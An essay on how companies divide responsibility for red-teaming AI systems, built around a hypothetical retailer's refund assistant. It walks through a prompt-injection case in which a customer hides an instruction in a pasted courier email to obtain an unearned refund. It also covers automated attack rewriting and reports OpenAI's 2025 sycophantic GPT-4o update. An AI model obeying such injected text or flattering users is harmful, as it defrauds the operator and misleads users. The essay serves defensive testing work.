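Microsoft uses a version of this for its responsible AI rules. Its president and chief technology officer lead a council of senior executives from every part of the business. Division leaders carry out the council's policies, and "champions" inside the product groups help with the daily work. When a team plans to release something with generative AI, an employee answers a few factual questions, and software assigns the case the requirements that match its risk. Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 such cases between July 2025 and June 2026.

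One of the products reviewed more closely was Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings for an office worker. The reviewers worked with Microsoft's central AI red team to decide which risks mattered most, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. The Cowork development team then ran the tests for those risks itself. Microsoft reports that Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance", but gives no attack success rate or basis for comparison. A company would want to keep such details from attackers, but a product team might also prefer not to share them with its own management.

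Supporters of this arrangement can point out that product teams know how customers use the product. Tori Westerhoff, a director on Microsoft's AI red team, credits them with this knowledge in Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*. Product teams can also test without waiting for another team. If the retailer raises the refund limit from $50 to $500, the engineer who made the change can rerun the refund attacks the same afternoon, while a central team may not hear about it for a month. The head of customer service is already accountable for what the assistant pays out, so it makes some sense for the same person to direct the testing.

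*5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026), written by consultants at Google's Mandiant, says businesses are under immense pressure to put new features and speed to market ahead of security. Interviews by Ren and colleagues show this pressure from the tester's side. A woman who tested an app for trying on clothes and makeup said early results fell short of what Apple's App Store required, and described a running joke that the product director and the red team are always on opposite sides. Most of the red teaming in the study began only after developers had built the software, when a serious finding means expensive rework.

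The bluntest accounts in the study come from outsourced testers, who in principle should be the most independent. One said that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that they should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another described an attack on weather-prediction software in which the testers reached the backend and could pause the sensors, before furious managers ordered them to stop. Moving testers out of the product team therefore doesn't remove the pressure, but it does mean that someone has to apply it deliberately, perhaps in an email that other people can read.

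If the testers sit inside a product team, there may be no test results to read. Two weeks before the holiday season, the retailer's security champion is also the engineer finishing the assistant's new returns feature. She will probably run out of time to test refund attacks, even if nobody tells her to skip them. If she does test them, her training may have covered known attacks on language models but not what a professional fraudster would do with a stolen account.

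### A dedicated AI red team

A dedicated AI red team tries to avoid these weaknesses by hiring for both kinds of skill. NVIDIA's consists of offensive security professionals and data scientists. NVIDIA accepts that a company could divide an assessment among separate teams, with responsible AI staff covering harm and abuse, but prefers to keep the skills in the same team or in adjacent ones because the members learn from each other. It points out that its security people have become authors on academic papers and its data scientists now get CVEs (entries in the public catalog of software flaws). These examples are better evidence of learning than of safer products.

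Google has a dedicated AI red team alongside its traditional one. Daniel Fabian, its director of red teaming, says the two should cooperate because a realistic attack on a model may have to begin with an ordinary break-in to an internal system. The traditional team sometimes gains that access for the AI team. Google's Trust and Safety team does its own red teaming for abusive content. Microsoft instead combines security and harmful content testing in one team. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led Microsoft's AI red team, said in a Microsoft article by Susanna Ray that security, responsible AI and safety are "different facets of the same coin".

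These teams are less separate from security than the word "dedicated" suggests. NVIDIA's works under information security, Google's belongs to a wider red teaming organization, and Microsoft's grew out of the company's earlier red teams in 2018. *Accelerate AI Transformation with Strong Security*, an undated Microsoft survey report, gives a similar picture for companies in general. Of its respondents, 45% had a dedicated team for the security of generative AI and another 35% planned one, and 64% said the team reports or will report to a security decision-maker. Microsoft sells security products, however, and the teams in the survey may not all do testing, since a team that secures AI might spend all its time on access controls and never attack anything. Still, for a company that wants a mixed team, the question of ownership may already be partly settled in favor of testers who report to the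 CISO, some of whom are data scientists.

Microsoft reserves its central red team for novel technologies and high-impact risks. This fits the company's 2023 promise that every high-risk AI system would go through independent red teaming before deployment. The team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about one and a half times as many as the year before. That number is roughly 4% of the number of releases the company reviewed, which was nearly 2,500. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different twelve-month periods, many of the releases must have been small features, and one operation can cover more than one product. But even if every operation had covered five releases, about four-fifths of the releases would have gone without one. Microsoft therefore needs its product teams to test as well, as Cowork's did. The red team has also automated part of its own work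 because the volume made fully manual testing impractical.

Queues at a central team also get worse faster than people expect. In the simplest model, requests arrive at random, tests vary at random in length and the team handles one at a time. If the team can finish $\mu$ tests a week and $\lambda$ requests arrive, the average time from request to result is

$$\frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}\ \text{weeks}.$$

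If a testing team can finish five tests a week and gets four requests a week, it returns results in one week on average. At 4.5 requests a week, the average rises to two weeks, and at 4.9 it rises to ten. A busy central team can therefore become too slow to be useful after the company launches just a few more chatbots. Product teams then start releasing without waiting for results, or stop requesting tests.

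Microsoft's red team finds problems but leaves others to fix them, so Westerhoff compares it to an indicator light rather than a mechanic. It also tests mainly before release. When the prompt changes three months later, the testers are busy with another product, and the product team can repeat the test only if they left their attacks in a form it can rerun. A dedicated team can also lack influence within its organization. In one government project that Ren and colleagues heard about, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers defending the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Either team would probably struggle to resist a vice president who wanted to launch on schedule.

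The retailer can't justify a permanent team for one assistant, but it could get much of the benefit by having a security engineer, one of its two ML people and an experienced customer-service agent test the assistant together for three days before each big change. The security engineer would target the order numbers, the ML specialist would vary the wording and repeat the attempts, and the agent would draw on the stories customers tell to get their money back. All three have other jobs, so the head of customer service and the CISO would have to agree in advance on who can call them away from those jobs.

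### Who is accountable in practice

All four arrangements require an organization to have decided who is in charge, and many haven't. The best figures come from Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu's survey of more than 300 security professionals. In *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, Zeltser (2026) reports that respondents most often named the CISO or central security leadership as primarily accountable for AI security decisions, but at fewer than half of the organizations. One in eight said several leaders share accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organization hadn't yet established who is accountable.

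Zeltser asked about decisions on how to secure AI, which cover more than testing, so a CISO could be accountable for them while the ML team runs every attack. The sample probably also leans towards organizations where security has a strong role, because Zeltser recruited through an open, anonymous call and asked people to pass the survey to a peer who owns AI security. A survey by the AI security company Acuvity gave a very different result, according to Security Magazine. The chief information officer led AI security at 29% of organizations, followed by the chief data officer at 17%, infrastructure teams at 15% and CISOs at 14.5%. Some of the difference may come from the wording, since leading the work is not the same as being accountable for decisions, but who answered probably matters more. The results are too far apart to say with confidence whether the CISO is normally in charge.

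Zeltser also found that respondents whose organizations hadn't established who is accountable were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose CISO was accountable. Zeltser takes this to mean that many of these organizations haven't yet made a deliberate decision about securing AI, but cautions that the group is small. It is one in eight of 300 respondents, or about 38 people. If 30% of them had no dedicated control, compared with 15% of the roughly 140 respondents with an accountable CISO, the margin of error on that 15-point difference would be about 16 points. A doubling of this size could therefore be due to chance.

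Even if the link is real, it might not mean that naming an owner leads to controls. A company that started using AI last spring may not have had time to name an owner or add controls. Companies without a dedicated control may also still have some protection, because respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had. Zeltser's advice to settle accountability first is still sensible, mainly because it takes so little effort. For companies that split the work among teams, Zeltser recommends naming an owner for each defensive task on each type of AI asset, so that no shared task is left without someone responsible for it. At the retailer, this would mean one owner for testing the refund tool and possibly another for testing what the assistant reads.

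Naming an owner may not end disputes over who owns AI security. HiddenLayer (2026), which sells AI security software that includes simulated attacks, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders, and 73% reported internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. In Zeltser and Yu's survey, only about a quarter of respondents lacked a primary owner. If the two surveys described the same organizations, and the rest all had an owner, about half of organizations would have both an owner and a conflict. That is plausible, since a CISO can be formally accountable while the product team refuses to let anyone change its prompt. But "conflict" could cover anything from one tense meeting to a lasting dispute, and HiddenLayer has an interest in describing the problem as serious. Controls include filters and permissions as well as tests, so the 73% can't be read as the share of companies with conflict over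 red teaming.

Stephens reports that formal ownership of offensive security for AI was widespread in HackerOne's survey of 303 security leaders. The owners were often a mix of internal security teams, internal AI or MLOps teams and outside providers. Yet 84% of the organizations had an AI-related attack or vulnerability within a year. Stephens concludes that ownership is necessary but not sufficient, although the survey has sometimes been used as evidence that ownership achieves little. According to Stephens, the owner also needs a repeating cycle of finding, checking and fixing problems.

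This is plausible, but the survey can't establish either part of it. HackerOne surveyed only people who help manage or test AI systems, which excluded most organizations with no owner. Without those organizations for comparison, we can't tell whether having an owner reduced incidents.

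## Who writes the tests and keeps them current

Even after the retailer names an owner for testing, someone has to write each attack case, decide what the assistant should do in response, and notice when the case no longer makes sense. No single team knows enough to do all of this, as the history of one case shows.

### The life of one attack case

Suppose the retailer pays refunds above $50 only after its warehouse has recorded the return. A customer who bought a lamp for $180 keeps it, asks the assistant for a refund and pastes in what looks like a long email from the courier. He has hidden a one-sentence prompt injection near the bottom, between the courier's address and a privacy notice. In it, he claims that the returns desk already has the lamp and tells the assistant to refund the full price without checking the warehouse record.

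A test for this attack starts with a threat model, which sets out who would try it, what they would gain and how their text would reach the model. The security team knows that fraudsters forge documents and share tricks that work. It may not know about the $50 rule or that honest customers often paste courier emails into the chat, but any customer-service agent could explain both. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, assign threat modeling to the model's developers because it estimates how badly an attack would hurt the business. They leave the attacks to an independent security team, which finds out how likely the attacks are to succeed. At the retailer, the damage depends on the refund rules, so the product team is a better source for that estimate than the two people who configured the model.

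The security engineer then writes the forged email. The ML team suggests variants, such as a version in Spanish or one with the instruction in the middle, because a model that ignores an instruction in one wording may follow it in another. A language model can help write these variants. One red teamer interviewed by Ren and colleagues needed large amounts of convincing misinformation, so he had ChatGPT rewrite a single item many times, and his whole team adopted the method.

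Before anyone runs the attack, the retailer has to define acceptable behavior, which takes mostly product knowledge. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on web-browsing agents, also defines what counts as success before trying an injection. For the lamp, the definition could require the assistant to check the warehouse record, neither pay nor promise a refund, and explain how to send the lamp back. "The assistant does not pay" would be incomplete, because the assistant could withhold the payment but tell the customer that his money is on its way, which leaves the retailer with a written promise. It could also accuse an honest customer of fraud.

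Writing the definition down early also helps keep it from shifting as people read the results. Lee and Kahng (2025) discuss "criteria drift", the tendency of people's standards to change as they look at a model's outputs, in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*. A tester who has read forty polite but wrong promises may start to find them harmless. Sometimes the new standard is better, in which case the team should change the definition openly and rescore the old responses.

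The measured attack success rate depends heavily on how responses are scored. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automatic scorers on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models, and the rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the scorer. On one five-point scale, moving the cutoff from three to five cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. In the lamp example, a short script can check whether the refund tool made a payment, but a person or a second language model has to judge whether the assistant promised a refund. The ML team knows how to set up a model as a judge and compare its results with human labels. The product team should supply those labels because it wrote the definition.

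The next decision is how often the assistant may fail. Chishti and colleagues want the company that deploys a model to write its own "production contract", with a separate threshold for each category of risk. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of tests on complex backend code and have no security violations. They concede that they set the thresholds in their own trial by intuition, and that nobody knows how many runs are enough.

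Some arithmetic helps with the number of runs. If the assistant withstands the forged email in all $n$ independent runs, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

That is about 14% after 20 runs and 1% after 300, so "no failures" is a weak result if the team tried only 20 times. But a rule of no failures in 300 runs would block about a quarter of releases even if the true failure rate were only 0.1%, since $1 - 0.999^{300} \approx 26\%$. The ML team can do this calculation, but the head of customer service has to decide how many false promises the retailer can accept. For the payment, if ordinary code enforces the warehouse check, a single failure means there is a bug.

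The case also has to be rerun when the system changes. The product team knows when the prompt or the refund rules change, and the ML team knows when it switches model versions. For changes the supplier doesn't announce, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning the model version where possible and keeping a few canary cases that reveal shifts in the model's characteristic behavior. If there isn't time to run everything, *CASPER* (2026) proposes grouping the cases and starting with the groups that the change is most likely to have broken.

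A new version of the judge should also trigger a rerun. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied language models that judge search results and found that newer versions lost some of the abilities of older ones. If the retailer's judge changes, the lamp case could start failing even though the assistant behaves as before. The ML team can catch this by having the new judge score a stored set of old responses.

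The test case will eventually need revision. If the retailer decides to refund anything up to $200 without a return, because used lamps cost more to ship than they are worth, paying the $180 becomes correct and the old test would count it as a failure. The product team has to tell the maintainer about the new limit, and the security engineer can then change the price in the test to $280 and leave the attack unchanged.

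Retiring a test case makes sense when the route of attack disappears, for example if the retailer replaces the chat with a form that has no free-text fields. A long record of passes is a poor reason to delete a case. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that resistance to attack improved with a new model and then got worse in a point release. A more capable model doesn't make old cases unnecessary either. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, a judge model rated 26.3% of attacks on GPT-5 as successful, compared with 8.4% of attacks on the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

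### Who is responsible for each step

For the retailer, a reasonable division of the work would be:

| Step | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Security engineer | CISO | Product team, customer-service staff |
| Attack | Security engineer | CISO | ML team, customer-service staff |
| Acceptable behavior | Product manager | Head of customer service | Security team |
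| Scoring method | ML team | CISO | Product team |
| Pass threshold | Product manager | Head of customer service | ML team, security team |
| Rerun trigger | Product engineers | Head of customer service | ML team, security team |
| Revision of the attack | Security engineer | CISO | ML team |
| Revision of the expected behavior | Product manager | Head of customer service | Security team |
| Retirement | Security engineer | CISO | Product team, ML team |

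The CISO is accountable for scoring because the ML team chose the model and would otherwise be grading its own choice. A bank that trains its own fraud detector would probably assign the first two rows to the ML team as well.

Published role lists are little help in deciding who should write and maintain the tests. AWS's *MLOPS02-BP01 Establish ML roles and responsibilities* warns against undefined or overlapping responsibilities and suggests nine roles, from domain expert to prompt engineer. None of the descriptions includes attacking the system or maintaining the attacks.

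People are most likely to argue about who defines acceptable behavior. The security team can object that a product manager under pressure will stop counting some failures as failures, for instance by treating a false promise from the assistant as only a customer-service problem. The product manager can reply that security staff would make the assistant refuse even legitimate requests.

The same response can be a failure under one reasonable policy and fine under another. Lee and Kahng tested this on content moderation for a student forum and for restaurant reviews. They wrote four sets of fixed rules for each, including one strict about politeness and another tolerant of harsh language. Their system then generated difficult inputs for each set. About 64% of these inputs made the model fail under the rules they were written for, but 92% made it fail under at least one of the four sets. So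 for roughly 28% of the inputs, the model passed under the intended rules but failed under another set. A security engineer can't settle such cases by knowing more about attacks, because the result depends on whose rules apply.

But testers who can't add to the definition they are given look for fewer kinds of failure. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees, a risk-management expert, wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of four to five thousand sensitive terms, from a list compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet. At a social media company, a four-person team divided up a keyword list and discussed nothing beyond it. Neither approach would have found a chatbot falsely promising a refund. The retailer could let the product team define acceptable behavior within limits set by the security team, such as never showing one customer another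 customer's address. Security staff should also be free to propose new kinds of failure.

The teams are also likely to disagree about when to delete a test. A product team that wants to launch has a motive to call a failing test obsolete, and sometimes it will be right. The security engineer who wrote the test has a motive to keep it, since she doesn't bear the delay and may be attached to her own work. The table assigns the decision to the security side because a wrongly deleted test is harder to notice than a wrongly kept one, which keeps failing until someone looks at it. The product team should be able to request a deletion and get an answer within a day or so. It is better to archive the test with a sentence explaining why than to erase it.

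AI coding assistants can also delete tests that no one decided to remove. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) found that when a program's behavior changed, language models wrote an average of 9.7 new tests and dropped 8.8 valid ones. They dropped more, 10.9, when the code looked different but did the same thing. These were tests of ordinary programs, but an engineer who asks an assistant to "update the tests" after editing the refund tool could lose the lamp case the same way. Requiring a person to approve every removal would prevent this.

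### What practitioners know about attacks

The division of work above assumes that security staff can attack a model and that ML staff can recognize an attack. Older studies of adversarial machine learning give reasons to doubt both. This field covers attacks such as poisoning training data, copying a model, or altering an input so the model misclassifies it.

Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organizations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. At each, they spoke to a developer of machine-learning models and to the person in charge of securing the infrastructure, sometimes the same person. Only five organizations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. The number that lacked the right tools is given as 25 of 28 in the paper's introduction but 22 of 25 in its results, where three government bodies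 did not answer satisfactorily. The second figure is probably correct, but both are almost 90%. Ten of the organizations were in cybersecurity, so a more typical sample might have done worse.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners anonymously for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. Of the respondents, 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% of security and 28.7% of adversarial machine learning, and 17.3% reported all three. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities, including one for a toolkit that defends models against attack, which probably raised the last two figures. Only three respondents were product owners. The questionnaire also described a made-up attack, in which altered training data deletes a model that doesn't exist yet. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some were highly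 concerned about it, so self-reported answers on this subject need some caution.

The most detailed account is *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews averaging 80 minutes with 21 data scientists and engineers hired through the freelancing site Upwork. The job offer didn't mention security, so it shouldn't have attracted people with a special interest in it. Nearly half of the participants had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had tested a model for it before release. Several did try to break their models in other ways. One offered colleagues a treat if they could find an input that made his model fail. This is a good habit, but it tends to uncover odd inputs more than deliberate attacks. Some participants assumed that security staff or web developers would deal with attacks, and one described his own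 team and the security team as living in "two different sets of worlds".

In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. A sample of 12 is very weak evidence for this contrast. One of the security results has a $p$-value of 0.035 and one of the machine-learning results has 0.056, on either side of the usual 0.05 cutoff. The researchers ran six such tests, and neither security result would be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

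The study can't show change over time either, because Kakkad and colleagues recruited some of the professionals at a conference in 2023, the year Mink and colleagues published, and asked about concern more than knowledge. They also surveyed 15 students. Nearly all had taken part in hacking contests, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning through them. Awareness of prompt injection has probably grown, since anyone can try it by typing, and most of the executives in Pentera's survey said they test for it or similar attacks. But the people who adapt and configure the models may know less than those executives. Sending Grosse and colleagues' questionnaire to similar communities again, with prompt injection added, would be an inexpensive way to find out.

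### Color teams

*Color Teams for Machine Learning Development* (Kalin, Noever and Ciolino, 2021) proposes bringing this scattered knowledge together by giving people roles in more than one team. Security staff have long called attackers the red team and defenders the blue team. The paper adapts a wider scheme that adds a yellow team, which builds the system, and three teams that mix these colors. The orange team (red and yellow) teaches builders how attackers work. The purple team (red and blue) turns successful attacks into a standard set for each kind of model. The green team (blue and yellow) has to defend the model against that set while meeting the model's performance targets. If a fix would make the model miss those targets, the attack goes to a review board as an open risk.

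The green team's double duty is the best part of the idea. An easy way to stop the forged courier email is to have the assistant ignore all pasted text, but then honest customers couldn't forward a delivery notice. A team that has to meet both goals can't leave that problem to someone else. The scheme is weaker on independence. The purple team also plans defenses, so it may favor attacks it knows how to stop, and the green team decides which risks are still outstanding in a model it helped build. Kalin and colleagues present no trial of the scheme and leave planning and modeling each team's steps to future work.

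The retailer doesn't need six separate groups of people, because one person can belong to several teams. Kalin and colleagues say that a single person could do the orange team's job in a small organization. The security engineer and one member of the ML team could act as the purple team when they choose standard attacks, and the same ML specialist could act as the green team with a product engineer. This is close to the three-day joint test described earlier, except that somebody also keeps the attacks afterwards. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) mentions another color, "violet teaming", which also combines finding risks with solving them, and notes that the field still has no consensus on the scope or assessment criteria of AI red teaming.

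### How test suites go out of date

Many teams don't have much of a test suite to maintain. Lee and Kahng interviewed five practitioners in Korea who build applications on language models, including a banking chatbot, and found that the test cases were often just a list of examples in a shared document. In one team, three developers spent an hour or two typing in about 100 queries and settled on the prompt if the answers looked good. Another team could do a proper human review only about once a month. Five interviews can't show how common these practices are, but they are probably familiar to people who have worked on small product teams.

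When the author of such a list leaves, the reasons for each case are usually lost. The retailer's next security engineer might find a test in which the assistant must not refund a $180 lamp, with no mention of the warehouse rule. If the test fails, she can't tell whether the assistant or the test is wrong. She may delete it, or lower the threshold until it passes. Lee and Kahng's software asks for a short written reason whenever a user marks a response as wrong. It then generates three similar cases to check whether the reason holds more generally, and adds them to the suite. In a controlled study with 16 participants, people using the software built larger test sets than those using a simpler tool. The study was too short to show whether the written reasons help a successor.

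Test cases also lose value when the model changes, even if their author stays. A supplier may train its next model on well-known attacks, so the stored wording fails but a reworded version of the same attack still works. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with adaptive attacks, which are revised after each failure. Some defenses that did very well against the fixed attacks let through up to 50% of the adaptive ones. This probably overstates the gap, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases from a "vulnerable subset". Still, a fraudster will also try again after a failure, so the adaptive result may be closer to what the retailer faces.

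Testers can drop old attacks too early. When the risk expert tested the government chatbot, his manager told him to use his imagination, because engineers would already have blocked any strategy documented online. Rerunning the old attacks would have been an easy way to check that assumption.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) suggests treating a security benchmark like a consumer price index, a representative basket whose contents change as the world does. For the retailer, the basket item would be "a refund without a return", and this year's example would be the forged courier email. But changing the attacks makes results hard to compare over time, because a rise in failures might come from a weaker assistant or from better attacks. The retailer therefore still needs the frozen set described earlier, which would include previously observed failures under *Risk-based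 test framework for LLM features in regulated software*.

A few habits prevent most of this decay. A named maintainer gives the product team someone to tell when the $50 rule changes, and everyone else someone to ask when a test fails for no obvious reason. The retailer should also name a deputy, since the maintainer may be the person who leaves. Reviewing each case on a set date, perhaps every six months, catches changes that nobody reported. If a review is overdue, the case should keep running with a visible warning, because dropping overdue cases automatically would reward people for skipping reviews.

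A shared repository stores each attack with its reason, expected behavior, scoring method and change history. Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed doing something similar for the whole industry by adding attacks on machine learning to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques. Kalin and colleagues suggest that attackers log what worked and defenders log the remedy beside it. A company's own repository should be less open than a public catalog, because it would contain instructions for attacks that still sometimes work, such as ways to steal from a retailer.

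### What automated attack generation changes

Companies can now automate much of the test writing. *BrowseSafe++* includes a system that first tries a stored injection on an agent in a sandbox. If the attack fails, one component identifies which parts of the goal it missed, another works out why, and a third rewrites the injection. The system repeats this until an attack succeeds or it runs out of attempts. OpenAI's automated attacker for its browser agent works similarly. At a large company, the platform team that provides shared tools to product teams could run such a system against every assistant and add each successful attack to the right test suite.

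This moves some of the test writing to the platform team, mainly the wording and variants that the security engineer used to write by hand. But someone still has to tell the system what counts as success, and the platform team is unlikely to know about the $50 rule. Most of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed had high hopes for automated tools but little trust in the current ones. One who shared this view said that experts from each field must supply the first examples.

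Automation is riskier when the tool also decides what the right behavior is. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three software projects and had a language model write tests for the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests treated the fault as correct behavior, so they would fail once someone fixed it. Only 2.4% to 4.8% caught the fault, and this overstates what ordinary use would achieve, because the researchers kept failing tests that existing tools would have discarded. A tool that accepts only tests the current code passes can't catch a fault the code already has. If the refund assistant already accepts forged courier emails, a tool that takes the expected behavior from the assistant's responses will record the $180 refund as correct.

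Checking results can also become a bigger job than writing attacks was. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing tool that reported a large number of successful jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The share of reported successes that are real is

$$\frac{\pi\eta}{\pi\eta + (1-\pi)\phi},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of attempts that truly succeed, $\eta$ is the chance that the scorer flags a real success, and $\phi$ is the chance that it flags a harmless response. For the simple pattern-matching scorers that most such tools use by default, the paper puts $\eta$ at about 0.9 and $\phi$ at about 0.3. If the platform team runs 10,000 attacks on the refund assistant and 1% truly succeed, the scorer will flag 90 real successes and 2,970 harmless responses. Someone would have to read more than 3,000 transcripts, and 97% of them would be a waste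 of time.

Language models make better judges than pattern matching does. In *Risky-Bench* (2026), human checkers with a scoring guide corrected fewer than 5% of the automated verdicts. The judge in *When Scanners Lie* (2026) agreed with a human on 93% of 200 responses, with ten false alarms and four missed attacks. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) found only false alarms in the samples it audited. But when real successes are rare, even a low false-alarm rate leaves many flagged responses to read. If $\phi$ were 5% and everything else stayed the same, the retailer's judge would flag 585 responses, of which 90 would be real successes.

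The retailer can avoid much of this where money is involved by checking the payment log instead of the transcript, because the log shows whether a refund went through. A customer-service agent would still have to read the false promises, along with a sample of the responses that the judge passed, since a judge can miss attacks too.

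## Who can stop a release and who fixes what testing finds

A failed test protects people only if someone then holds back the release or repairs the system. The retailer has to decide who may do each before the first test fails, because a product manager two days from a launch is unlikely to agree to new rules.

### From a change to a decision

A small prompt change, such as a line a product engineer adds to shorten the assistant's replies, can cause problems that internal tests miss. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026, involving an instruction that limited the length of its coding agent's replies. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests. While investigating user complaints, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop in coding quality.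 Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it, and now runs a broad suite of evaluations for every change to that prompt. This case didn't involve security, but a rule that lets small changes skip the security tests would miss security problems in the same way.

Running every test on every change is slow and expensive. *Agent 评测，正在成为 AI 产品的新分水岭* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, suggests running the most important cases on every change, the whole suite at regular intervals and a full test before a new model goes live. It also suggests having people spot-check the riskiest areas. For the retailer, the most important cases might be the forged courier email and a dozen others about money and customer data.

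The tests should run automatically when someone edits the prompt, so that nobody has to remember to start them or decide whether the edit matters. Some changes don't go through the engineers' release system. If a customer-service supervisor can raise the refund limit on an administration screen, for example, the retailer has to connect that screen to the tests or take away the supervisor's access. According to Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, a summary of a European standard from December 2025, organizations should treat major updates as significant system changes and reassess their security. Someone other than the person waiting to release an update should decide whether it is major.

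The security engineer who maintains the suite should be the first to review a failure, because she can best tell a broken test from a broken assistant. The Huxiu article argues that an overall score doesn't help with a release decision, and that the report should name the problem, the component that caused it and who has to deal with it. A product manager can't do much with a drop in the score from 97% to 96%. It's more useful to know that the assistant has promised refunds for unreturned lamps in 6 of 20 runs since this morning's prompt change.

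At the retailer, a confirmed failure would block the release by default, and the product engineer could fix the problem and try again. Anyone who wants to release anyway would need an exemption from the person who answers for the possible loss. The head of customer service answers for refunds, and the CISO answers for customer data. The exemption should state what failed, why the release can't wait and when it ends. The risk owner decides whether to leave the flaw unfixed beyond that date.

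If the head of customer service and the CISO disagree, the dispute goes to the executive they both report to, and the old version stays in use until the executive decides. This favors the CISO, who could win most arguments just by answering slowly. To limit this, the product team can take the request straight to the executive if the CISO hasn't replied within one working day.

But when a scheduled run finds a flaw in the assistant that customers are already using, the flaw stays open while people discuss it. The engineer on call should be able to switch off the refund tool at any hour without asking anyone, and explain the decision later. The assistant could still answer questions and pass refund requests to employees. The retailer needs this switch anyway, because its release gate can't stop a change that the supplier makes on its own servers.

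### How binding a test result should be

A company can treat a failed test as advice, as a block that a manager can override or as a block that nobody can override. OpenAI treated some tests as blocks and others as advice when it reviewed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company's safety evaluations, which mostly covered harm by malicious users, could block a launch. OpenAI used its measures of hallucination and deception more to track progress. Some expert testers said the new model felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honest or sensible answers. The other evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

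OpenAI launched the update, and the model flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began a full rollback three days after completing the launch. It called the launch the wrong decision and promised to block future launches over behavior problems, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the user numbers look good. This is probably an improvement, but OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they have doubts about half of all updates, always obeying them could block many good ones.

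Giving advice lets testers report a hunch such as "it feels slightly off", which would never qualify as a pass threshold. But the product team can ignore advice without consequence, and testers who notice this may stop trying or start to exaggerate. Requiring the product manager to answer each warning in writing would take a few minutes and make warnings harder to ignore.

A gate that a manager can override makes a named person responsible for the decision, but it works badly when there are many false alarms. Suppose the retailer makes 200 releases a year, four of which have a serious flaw, and the gate catches all four but also blocks ten good releases. A manager who overrides every block will be right ten times out of fourteen. This can seem like good judgment until one of the four flawed releases lets fraudsters empty the refund budget. Testers who want managers to take blocks seriously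 therefore need to repair unreliable tests quickly.

Researchers at Princeton favor something closer to a binding gate. They compare reliability to aviation safety and want companies to set minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before deploying an agent. This protects testers from a manager's pressure over a particular release, but a product team might still ask for a lower threshold, describe a change as too small to test, or rerun the suite until it passes. If a version that ought to fail has a 50% chance of passing by luck, three attempts give it an 87.5% chance of passing at least once ($1 - 0.5^3$). All runs of the same version should therefore count together. The researchers also found little progress in agents' consistency, so luck will keep affecting the results.

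A binding gate can also block a repair. Suppose a new version closes a leak of customer addresses but is still vulnerable to the forged email, as the current version is. Blocking the new version keeps the leak open and does nothing about the email. It makes more sense to block a new version only if it is worse than the current one. Under that rule alone, old flaws would never hold up a release and teams could put off fixing them, so each old flaw needs its own deadline, after which it does block releases.

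The retailer could use all three. Paying without a warehouse record or showing one customer another's address would always block a release unless the current version is just as bad. False promises would block a release unless the head of customer service grants an exemption. A tester's unease would count as advice that needs a written answer.

### Whether a person must approve a pass

Companies also have to decide whether software alone can approve a release that passes its tests. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that companies became more cautious about this in the summer of 2026. In VentureBeat's August survey, 56% of respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents either let automated evaluations alone approve certain production changes or were building towards it within a year, down from 75% in July. In August,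 32% already allowed it, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

August's survey had 140 respondents and July's had 108, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026). In random samples of about that size, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 13 points, and the drop was 19 points. But the samples weren't random, since VentureBeat's readers and panel members chose to take part. August also had more respondents with the final say on buying AI, but that can't easily explain the drop, because in both months those respondents were more open to automated approval than respondents as a whole.

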